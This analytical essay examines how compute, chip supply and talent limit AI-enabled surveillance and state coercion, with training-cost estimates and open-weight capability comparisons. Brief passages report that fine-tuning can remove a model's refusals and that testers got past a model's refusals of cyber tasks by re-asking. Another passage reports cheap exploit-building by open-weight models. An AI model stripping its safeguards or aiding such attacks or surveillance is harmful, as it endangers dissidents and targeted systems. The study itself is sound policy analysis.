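# How compute, chips and specialist talent limit AI-enabled state coercion

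## What coercive capacity is and what AI adds to it

Coercive capacity is the ability of a state or group to find people, threaten them and use force against them. Police forces, secret services, armies and militias supply it, and for most of history its size depended on how many people a ruler could pay, train and trust. Artificial intelligence (AI) can do part of that work, such as matching a face in a crowd to a name, ranking a list of suspects or steering a drone. The most capable AI runs on chips that very few firms can make, and building or adapting it takes engineers whom governments and companies compete to hire. How much these shortages limit a government seeking more coercive power depends on which parts of coercion need chips and engineers.

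Political scientists usually treat coercive capacity as one component of state capacity. Hanson (2018), in *State Capacity and the Resilience of Electoral Authoritarianism*, lists it alongside the capacity to raise revenue and to administer policy. He takes it to mean that a state can dominate society, keep order, overcome opposition by force and defend its territory. Levitsky and Way (2012), in *Measuring Organizational Power*, score regimes on scope and cohesion. Scope is how far the security apparatus reaches, and a state scores "high" on it if that apparatus is large, well equipped and present across the whole country, with agencies able to watch and repress opponents down to the village or neighbourhood. Cohesion is whether the people in the apparatus obey.

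*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) defines coercive capacity differently, as the extent to which the executive monopolises force and other compulsion. A president with total control of a tiny police force would score high on this definition and low on Hanson's. Hanson's definition is the relevant one here because chips and engineers affect how much coercion a state can carry out.

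Both the amount of coercive capacity and the willingness to use it matter for how regimes end. Albertus and Menaldo (2012), in *Coercive Capacity and the Prospects for Democratization*, assembled worldwide data for 1950 to 2002 and found that autocracies with more coercive capacity were less likely to democratise. Bellin (2012), in *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East*, concluded from the Arab Spring that differences in security forces' will to repress were pivotal in determining which regimes survived.

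Coercive capacity is hard to measure. Researchers mostly count soldiers and military budgets, but Hanson points out that armies do not carry out day-to-day repression, that both figures rise in wartime anyway, and that very effective coercion may leave little to observe. The size of a security force can also mislead. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, was the largest in the world per head of population, but when its minister ordered mass arrests on October 8, 1989 to stop the protests, the local offices ignored him.

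Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers*, who tell that story, built a model of how a large budget can buy so little. A ruler gives a security chief a budget B. The chief spends S on security and pockets the rest. The regime survives with probability αS, where α is the service's competence, and if it falls the chief loses a fraction γ of what he took. His best choice is

S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ), or zero if that comes out negative.

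In the model, even a chief who would lose everything with the regime (γ = 1) steals half the budget. With a budget of 0.6, full competence and γ = 0.8, he spends 0.175, less than a third of what he received. At γ = 0.5 he spends nothing. The model has one ruler, one agent and no data, so it cannot be used to estimate the scale of theft in any real country. It does show why purchases are a poor guide to capacity, and there is no obvious reason why less would be stolen from a camera contract than from a payroll.

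### Finding, deciding, applying force

"Capacity" can explain an outcome only if we specify what the state has the capacity to do. *State Capacity as a Conceptual Variable* illustrates this with Afghanistan. Saying that an insurgency broke out there in 2006 because the state had low capacity is circular if "capacity" means the capacity to prevent insurgencies. Dividing coercion into tasks avoids this circularity and separates jobs that need very different amounts of computing. To coerce people, a state has to find them, decide whom to act against, and apply force or threaten it credibly.

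AI has gone furthest in finding people. In 2019 the activist Nikolay Glukhin staged a one-man demonstration, and the Moscow metro's face-recognition system identified him. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), who describe the case in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, think such systems are good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, but much worse at picking unknown dissidents out of a population.

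When a state decides whom to act against, AI can sort and rank the possible targets, but a person usually still approves the decision. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, analysed requests for proposals for AI systems published by China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), some of which sought decision-support systems for tactical choices such as targeting. The PLA wants these systems partly to make up for what it sees as weaknesses in its officer corps, hoping that software can substitute for scarce skilled people.

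Applying force is the most physical task. A small computer on board an armed drone can keep it on course towards a vehicle after jamming has cut the operator's radio link. States can also compel people without weapons. In Henan province in 2022, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, local officials reportedly stopped bank depositors from travelling to a protest by remotely turning their covid health codes red. The officials chose whom to stop and used the code system instead of a police cordon.

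Most force still comes from people with guns. Iran had installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but they did not keep millions of people off the streets in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have passed thirty thousand. More AI chips would have done little to help the regime that month.

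A government can get some obedience from AI it does not have, because people who believe that a system sees everything may censor themselves whether or not they are being watched. This requires no computing power while people believe it, but Anastasopoulos and Lian call it a bluff and expect it to fail once people see the system make mistakes.

Sania and colleagues trace six systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, face-recognition vans in Britain and a Russian system called Sfera, and find features in them that enable authoritarian practices under both democratic and autocratic governments.

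The same supply of chips can matter a great deal to a state, somewhat to a militia and hardly at all to a faction inside a government. A militia has no population register or national camera network, but it does not need them to hold only a valley or a city district. It is limited to hardware it can buy or steal and AI models that somebody else trained. For a faction inside a government, such as a presidential guard or an interior ministry, the databases, weapons and computers already exist. Its difficulty is getting enough people to go along, so AI that replaces those people could make coups easier.

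### The computing behind the tasks

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of an AI model into development and deployment. Most of the computing in development goes into training, which happens once for each version of a model. A computer works through a large body of data and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, until its outputs are good enough. The amount of computing depends on the number of parameters, the amount of data and how many times the computer goes over that data. Engineers measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

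Inference is running the finished model. Each use takes very little computing power compared with training, but the total grows with every use, so a city that compares faces around the clock needs a continuous supply of computing power.

Both jobs can run on AI accelerators, which are data-centre chips built for this kind of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. Large training runs link thousands of them. An edge module is a much smaller and cheaper computer inside a device such as a drone or a camera. It runs a compact model, already trained elsewhere, and needs no connection to a data centre.

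A trained model is a file that people can copy. Sastry and colleagues base their argument on the difference between data, algorithms and trained models, which spread easily, and hardware, which somebody has to make and ship. A militia that copies a model avoids the cost of training one. A state that cannot train a leading model may still be able to run one, while a state that owns a good model may lack the accelerators to apply it to every camera feed in the country.

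### Binding constraints, levels and delays

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets the limit, so that adding more of the other inputs changes little. In an invented example, each police surveillance team in a city needs 100 cameras, one accelerator and five officers. The city has 10,000 cameras, 150 accelerators and 300 officers. That is enough cameras for 100 teams and accelerators for 150, but only enough officers for 60, so the city fields 60 teams.

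| Change | Teams the cameras allow | Teams the accelerators allow | Teams the officers allow | Teams in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 150 | 60 | 60 |
| Double the accelerators | 100 | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| Halve the accelerators | 100 | 75 | 60 | 60 |
| Remove 80% of the accelerators | 100 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Double the officers | 100 | 150 | 120 | 100 |

In this example, officers are the limiting input, so doubling or halving the number of accelerators changes nothing. A government that halves a rival's chip supply may therefore leave the rival's coercive capacity intact. Doubling the number of officers helps until there are too few cameras. Real inputs are less rigid than this, since a police force short of officers can buy software that lets three do the work of five. Much of AI's contribution to coercion comes from changing the proportions in which inputs are needed, and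 therefore which input limits capacity.

The table shows levels of capacity, but not how fast a state can raise them. Suppose the city has only 60 accelerators, enough for its 60 teams, and wants to reach the 100 teams that its cameras allow. Its police academy trains 60 officers a year, enough for 12 more teams. Even if the city can buy chips freely, it will need three years and four months to reach 100 teams, because the academy limits how fast it can add them.

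If a foreign government now blocks sales of accelerators for two years, the city stays at 60 teams while its new officers wait for the chips. When the block ends, the city buys them and jumps to 84 teams, the number it would have had without the block, and it still reaches 100 in the same month. A four-year block would delay that date by eight months. Only a permanent block that nobody evades would keep the city at 60. A temporary block can still be worthwhile, because somebody organising a protest in the second year would face 60 teams instead of up to 84.

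Some limits may be permanent. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that dissidents are so rare that even an accurate mass-screening system will mostly flag innocent people, however much processing power it has. If they are right, this limits how precisely a ruler can target dissidents. A ruler willing to arrest innocent people can still coerce a great many, but would face the backlash that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe.

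### Whether scarce chips give outsiders a lever

Some hope that whoever controls the chips can hold back repression and war. Sastry and colleagues make the general case for controlling computing power. Large AI projects are detectable because they take thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, computing power is easy to count, and a handful of firms dominate several steps of production. CSET applies similar reasoning to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). It found evidence that the PLA seeks advanced American-designed chips and uses language models trained on American hardware, and it expects that looser export controls would help the PLA build surveillance and command systems.

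Sceptics answer that most coercion needs too little computing for these limits to matter. They can cite Sastry and colleagues, who concede that controls on computing will probably miss small-scale uses such as specialised military AI, and who would exempt small-scale computing from the controls. Sastry and colleagues also define "AI chips" as high-end data-centre parts, which excludes an edge module in a drone. CSET found that most of the PLA requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which it takes as a sign of experimentation and rapid prototyping. Such projects seem unlikely to need large numbers of accelerators, but a cheap contract can rely on an expensive model that another organisation trained.

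Both expectations can be right about different tasks. The disagreement is mostly about how many accelerators a given use requires and how many the state can still get once controls are in place. A control works only when it leaves the state with fewer accelerators than the use requires. That might happen with a large language model that reads a whole population's messages, but it is much less likely with a licence-plate reader.

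## How much computing and time it takes to train a model

A shortage of accelerators should matter most when a state wants to train a leading model of its own. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. A short formula gives the length of the training run:

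training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Peak speed is the maker's figure for the most arithmetic a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a real job achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

Engineers estimate the total FLOP needed to train a language model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

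### Checking the formula against DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and published nearly all the numbers needed for the formula. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The model is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many smaller ones, and it sends each token to only a few of them. It therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Only the parameters in use count towards the training compute, so the rule of six gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

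DeepSeek's engineers count slightly more. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, give about 250 billion FLOP per token, or 3.7×10^24 in all. They measured 385 trillion useful operations per second on each chip, which is 38.9% of the peak. The formula then gives

3.7×10^24 ÷ (2,048 × 3.85×10^14) ≈ 4.7 million seconds, or 54 days.

The technical report puts the main stage of training at 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. Preparing the model for longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the final adjustments took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million chip-hours, or just under two months on the same chips.

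All of those figures come from DeepSeek, so their agreement does not independently confirm them, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubt them. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) supports them with an outside estimate of about 2.5 million chip-hours, based on the model's size and general scaling formulas. DeepSeek's published cost of $5.6 million is easier to misread because it assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and leaves out all the earlier research and failed experiments.

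Utilisation can make as much difference as the choice of chip. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run on Nvidia's much newer B300 chips. The run reached 21% of peak speed while running steadily and averaged 18% including restarts. A B300 has more than twice the peak speed of an H800, but at 18% it did about 405 trillion useful operations per second, hardly more than DeepSeek got from its older H800s. Anyone who estimates a rival's capacity by multiplying chip count by peak speed could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

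### The largest runs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the largest known training run used about 5×10^26 FLOP. That run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch labels the estimate speculative. It lists no figure for the leading closed models of 2026, so there may have been larger runs since. The table applies the formula to runs the size of Grok 4's and DeepSeek-V3's, assuming each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations per second.

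| Chips | Run of 3.7×10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-V3) | Run of 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 years | about 400 years |
| 2,048 | 52 days | 19 years |
| 10,000 | 11 days | 4 years |
| 200,000 | 13 hours | 72 days |

The table slightly understates training times on the largest clusters, because utilisation tends to fall as engineers link more chips together. A state with 10,000 accelerators could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 every two weeks, but would need four years to train one like Grok 4. Epoch finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, leading models would use about 600 times as much training compute by the time the state finished as when it started.

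The capacity of the largest data centres is also growing quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre at the time could do more than 20 training runs a month, each the size of the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

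### Why developers do not simply train for longer

A state short of chips might accept the four-year run. The trouble is that a competitor who starts later, with better chips and better methods, can finish first. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a simple model. A developer has a fixed budget and must finish by date T. Starting at date S leaves T − S years for training, but waiting makes each dollar buy more. If the computing that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the total is proportional to

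e^(gS) × (T − S),

which is greatest when T − S = 1/g. The faster the technology improves, the shorter the best run.

Sevilla and colleagues estimate g at 0.28 a year from better hardware alone, which makes the best run length about 3.6 years. Including better algorithms raises g to 0.82 and shortens the best run to 1.2 years. Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with faster algorithmic progress, at threefold a year, and got 8.6 months, with a range of about 6 to 14. The length of leading training runs has been growing 1.4-fold a year and would reach that length around 2027. After that, developers could keep increasing training compute at the old pace only by adding chips faster.

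*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that past training runs stayed within all but the shortest of the limits that Sevilla and colleagues calculated, but that the data did not support their account of how developers choose a run's length. Breakdowns also discourage long runs. Sevilla and colleagues cite engineers at Meta who could not keep a cluster of 128 machines training for more than a day or two without a failure that someone had to fix by hand.

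A state that cannot buy better chips would have less reason to delay training, but it could still copy better algorithms as they were published. If its hardware did not improve and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the best length for a training run would rise only from 8.6 months to about 11. In 11 months, 10,000 chips could do roughly 1.1×10^26 FLOP. That is less than a quarter of Grok 4's total, but five times the 2.1×10^25 that Epoch estimates for GPT-4 and about thirty times the total for DeepSeek-V3. Such a state would fall behind the leaders but could still train a very useful model.

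### The models that coercion mostly uses

Police forces and armies mostly use far smaller models. A face-recognition system converts each face into a list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. Once the network is trained, adding a suspect to a watchlist takes one photograph and no further training. Object detectors, which find vehicles or people in an image, and speech recognisers, which turn recorded calls into text, are also specialised networks.

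Image classification, which assigns a picture to a category, uses the same broad kind of network as face recognition and object detection. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report that training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also report that training AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts protein shapes, took 10^20 FLOP. The table compares these figures with the cost of language models. Where only the FLOP are known, it assumes 4×10^14 useful operations per second and DeepSeek's $2 per chip-hour.

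| Training job | Chip-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 2021 | not given | $5 |
| Specialised model the size of AlphaFold | 70 | $140 |
| Final adjustment of DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| All of DeepSeek-V3's official training | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Language model the size of Grok 4 | 350 million | $700 million |

A working face recogniser learns from many more images than a benchmark classifier and has to cope with bad light and turned heads. Even if it cost a thousand times as much to train as the 2021 classifier, it would still cost only $5,000. A speech recogniser that needed a hundred times AlphaFold's compute would cost about $14,000 to train, and 64 chips could train it in under five days. These multiples are guesses, but they would have to be several hundred times too low for the cost to approach DeepSeek-V3's.

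Training data can be harder to get than chips for models like these. Pilz and colleagues point out that good data is decisive in many specialised fields and could give whoever holds it a considerable advantage. States are unusually well placed because, unlike a militia, a ministry that issues passports and identity cards already has labelled photographs of most adults.

### Getting a model without training one

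The simplest way to avoid training a model is to download an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. According to Barnett, the largest such models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Zhao and colleagues report that the full DeepSeek-V3 model can run at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server that has a consumer graphics chip and costs about $10,000. That is fast enough for a small intelligence unit but too slow to read a country's messages. China's army already builds on models that others have trained.

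Downloadable (open-weight) models are weaker than the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Epoch AI measures the gap with an index that combines many capability tests. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch compares the difference in scores to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

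The lag between open-weight and closed models matters more in cyber attacks, where an attacker may need to act before someone fixes the software. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, 2026), published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute, tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and on attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models four months older. On the networks, it matched one almost seven months older. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

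One of AISI's networks had about 20 machines, and breaking through it took 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model, as far as step 11 and then stalled. The network had no active defenders, so even the models that got further might do worse against a well-guarded target.

The length of the lag is uncertain. *How far behind are open models*, another LessWrong post, compared public tests with private ones that developers could not have prepared for, and found that the public tests may understate the gap by almost half, so a lag of four months could be closer to eight. AISI also warns that its figure does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in cyber skill that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart,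 judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, using the newer GLM-5.3. The gap in cyber skill is therefore probably about half a year, and it may not be closing.

A downloaded model may not do exactly what a police force or an army wants. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new examples, can teach it a local dialect, the format of an intelligence report or the look of a particular vehicle. This takes little computing because the model has already learnt most of what it needs. The final adjustment of DeepSeek-V3, which included fine-tuning, took under 0.2% of the run's chip-hours and would have lasted a little over three days on 64 chips. Teaching a model hard new skills by trial and error can take far more. Fine-tuning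 can also stop a model from refusing harmful requests. AISI's testers had little need for this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, because when it occasionally refused a cyber task, they asked again.

Distillation copies abilities from a model without needing its parameters. A developer sends questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek did this with two of its own models, training V3 on material from R1, a model that works through problems step by step. V3 became better at reasoning because it picked up R1's way of checking its work. The published cost of V3 covers only its official training, so it leaves out whatever R1 cost.

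Somebody still has to pay for the strong model, and its owner can try to shut out customers who appear to be copying it. A state that relies on distillation therefore needs continued access to the strong model. A state that uses a downloaded model does not depend on the owner in this way, because nobody can take the file back.

### How better algorithms lower the bar

The compute needed for a given capability also falls every year as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. For image classification, Pilz and colleagues cite a study that found the requirement halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The rate for language models is much less certain, and Barnett cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold reductions a year.

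How long a chip shortage can hold a state back depends heavily on which of those estimates is right. Take again the run that would occupy 10,000 chips for four years. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a state that waits two years could reach the same capability with a run of about five months. If it improves sixtyfold a year, the state could wait one year and then finish the run in 24 days. A policy that delays a state by several years at the threefold rate would delay it by little more than one year at the sixtyfold rate.

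DeepSeek-V3 is a common example of such progress. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out a few months earlier and performed about as well or worse. Llama took 30.8 million chip-hours to train, eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3, even though it was trained on better chips. Most of the difference seems to come from DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design. According to Zhao and colleagues, Llama needs almost ten times as much computing per token because it uses all of its parameters for every token.

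Epoch's estimates include an even larger gap. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored about the same on Epoch's index as Grok 4, which came out six months earlier, but used roughly one eighty-sixth of the training compute. I doubt that algorithms explain the whole difference, because the figure for Grok 4 is speculative, xAI may have used its chips inefficiently, and Moonshot could have learnt from the outputs of stronger models. Even so, a cluster the size of DeepSeek's could repeat Kimi K2.5's training in about three months.

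Large developers can use better algorithms too, so these improvements don't mean that small developers catch up. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" lets more people afford a capability that already exists, while the "performance effect" lets those who were already spending the most reach new capabilities. If efficiency triples, a state with 10,000 chips can do what used to take 30,000, while a company with 200,000 can do what would have taken 600,000. The company keeps its lead, and in practice leading developers also increase their spending faster than everyone else.

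That lead matters less once performance on a task nears its ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which computers have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Epoch AI records that one digit recogniser from 2011 took four days to train. A single chip doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second could now repeat that training in just over two minutes, and a company with 200,000 chips would gain almost nothing by training a better one. Pilz and colleagues think that face recognition is also close to a ceiling, with error rates as low as one in a thousand on visa photographs. Faces in street camera footage are much harder to recognise, but the failures often come from blurred images or hidden faces, which more training can only partly make up for.

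### Where training compute still binds

Training compute is therefore not what limits face recognition, number-plate reading, object detection or call transcription. A state that loses 90% of its accelerators can still train such models, and a group with none can download them. The same is true of language models that summarise reports or sort intercepted messages, if last year's quality is good enough. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from at most a year earlier. They are also getting cheaper to run, though running one across a whole population is a separate problem from training it.

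The computing needed for training still limits a state that must have a better model than its opponent. Pilz and colleagues observe that a small advantage can bring a very large reward in zero-sum contests, and cyber attack is often such a contest. An attacker can use a flaw in a program only until someone fixes it. If the defenders of a bank or a defence ministry have a model that is six months ahead, they may find and fix the flaws that the attacker's model can find. To beat them, the attacker needs the newest closed model or the chips to train an equal, and very few states have either.

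Dissidents are easier targets than ministries or banks. They may use old phones, install updates late and have no security staff, so a model six months behind the best ones can be good enough to break into their devices. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000. A secret service could use that method without training a model. The shortage of training compute probably protects ministries and banks from a weaker state much better than it protects that state's own people.

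The delay of four to seven months also depends on companies continuing to give their models away. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek have published leading models in full, but Alibaba, another large Chinese developer, already offers some of its Qwen models only as a service. If the others did the same, states and militias could keep the models they had already downloaded but would get no better ones for free. They would then have to wait until better algorithms let them train the next generation on their own chips. That might take a year or two for a state with 10,000 accelerators and much longer for a militia with a few dozen.

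## How fast the supply of advanced AI chips can grow

A state that wants more accelerators has to get them from a supply chain in which most steps are each controlled by one to three firms. The chain's output has grown quickly. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI (2026), estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power is 17.1 million H100-equivalents and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. An H100-equivalent is the amount of arithmetic one Nvidia H100 chip can do, so a faster chip counts as more than one. Emberson gives the same growth as a doubling time in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

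Supply in 2026 looks close to that trend. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s and more than the whole stock in Stanford's count. Nvidia's chips provide roughly 60% to 67% of the world's AI computing power. If its share of new chips is similar, all designers together will add 34 to 38 million H100-equivalents this year, compared with the roughly 39 million needed for 3.3-fold growth.

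The number of chips Nvidia sells is growing much less, from 4.5 million in 2025 to an expected 5.9 million. Much of the growth comes from faster chips. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said he expects the world to add AI data centres drawing 30 gigawatts of electricity in 2026, 50 in 2027, about 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. The newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so computing power can keep multiplying even as growth in gigawatts slows.

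### From design to data centre

| Step | Dominant firms | Time needed to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon; Huawei in China | About two years between Nvidia generations |
| Lithography machines | ASML, with mirrors from Carl Zeiss | Several years |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Years for a new plant |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Years; one new plant opens in 2030 |
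| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Seven to nine months for new machines |
| Servers | Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta | About three months to fill a finished building |
| Data centre | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | About two years |
| Power | Utilities and turbine makers such as GE Vernova and Siemens Energy | Turbine orders about two years ahead |

Nvidia designs chips but does not make them. A better design raises the computing power of every chip without a new factory, but the design still has to go through all the later production steps.

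Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* lists the Dutch company ASML as the only maker of EUV machines. Each machine costs about $400 million. Patel says that Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, now plans for about 100 machines a year by 2030, though earlier in 2026 it doubted that it would need so many. He thinks 100 is still too few to meet demand, but a surge in AI orders takes a long time to reach a mirror maker so far up the supply chain.

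TSMC, in Taiwan, does about 90% of the world's leading-edge chip fabrication. WireScreen puts South Korea's share at about 6%, the United States' at 3% and China's at 1%. TSMC's two most advanced processes were short of capacity in September, and Nvidia and Apple took most of the available capacity, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). A small customer with a good design may therefore be unable to find a manufacturer.

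High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Without enough of it, the processor sits idle. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make about 90% of the world's ordinary working memory (DRAM), and they use the same wafers to make HBM. HBM takes about three times as much silicon as ordinary DRAM for the same capacity, and Tom's Hardware's *Micron says the silicon gap between HBM and DDR5 is widening* reports that the difference grows with each generation.

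Packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks through thousands of tiny wires. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS. Larger packages take longer to test. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly need three to four times as long on test machines as the previous generation, and its new Rubin chips could need up to seven times as long.

The last steps are building the data centre and installing the servers, which happen at the buyer's chosen site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track one such site in Inner Mongolia, China. Huawei cleared the land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later. Four buildings are likely to be in use by the end of 2026. Each building takes about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation, and Epoch assumes that three months of that go to installing the servers. The site cost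 about $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre.

### Which step is scarcest in late 2026

Memory, packaging and electricity are all short, but memory will probably take the longest to fix.

Packaging capacity is tight, but TSMC can add lines fairly quickly. Its chief executive called capacity "extremely tight" in July, according to Wang (2026) in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, and in October the company was considering a price rise of up to 20%. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* relays a Taiwanese newspaper's figures of 130,000 and 200,000. On these figures, capacity would grow by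 between 54% and 114% in a year, if the machines arrive on time. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, puts the wait for the machines at seven to nine months or more.

Memory makers have no comparable way to double output in a year. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*, a Czech report on its third-quarter results. The company has already committed more than half of its planned 2027 and 2028 capacity in long-term contracts, and one of its new plants, costing $13 billion, will not open until 2030. Micron's chief executive expects supply to be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, which also cites a JP Morgan forecast that memory prices will have risen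 by 400% between 2024 and the end of 2026.

Memory makers profit when customers fear a long shortage and sign early, so their forecasts may exaggerate it. Nvidia's behaviour is better evidence. It buys more high-bandwidth memory than anyone else, yet Epoch AI reports that it is cutting the memory planned for next year's flagship chip. Early reports gave the chip one terabyte, but Nvidia is now exploring versions with as little as 192 gigabytes. It probably wouldn't do this if it had a better way around the shortage.

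The shortage could end suddenly. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) discusses the risk of overcapacity, and memory makers remember the last glut, in 2023, when prices collapsed and SK Hynix lost 7.73 trillion won. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* points out that a new plant is profitable only if today's demand outlasts several generations of chips, so manufacturers expand in stages. Their caution prolongs the shortage, and suppliers favour the largest cloud companies over smaller buyers, such as a government that needs a few thousand accelerators and has no standing contract.

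Electricity is a more local problem. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short by 2028. Patel's forecasts imply that the United States will add roughly 84 gigawatts in 2027 and 2028 together. Estimates like this depend on how many planned data centres will actually be built. In Britain, applications for grid connections rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, largely because of data-centre projects. Developers can have good reason to apply early and ask for more than they need, as TechRadar notes, so such totals are a poor guide to real demand. China, by contrast, added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, but it has too few chips to use it on.

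### Who holds the world's AI compute

Some published shares of the world's AI compute are based on where the chips are, others on who designed them, and others on who owns them.

| What the figure counts | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Computing power supplied since 2022, by location | June 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
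| Computing power by home of the chip's designer | End of 2025 | 96% | a small share |
| Computing power owned by five American cloud companies | End of 2025 | 71% | not applicable |

The May 2025 figures come from Epoch AI, which added up the clusters it could identify. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure. In October 2026 Epoch published a new estimate, listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and Chinese production.

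China's apparent fall from 15% to 10% may only reflect the change of method. The rise in the American share is probably real, because it also appears within the new series. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts the United States' share of new computing power at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. It reports that China has 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker.

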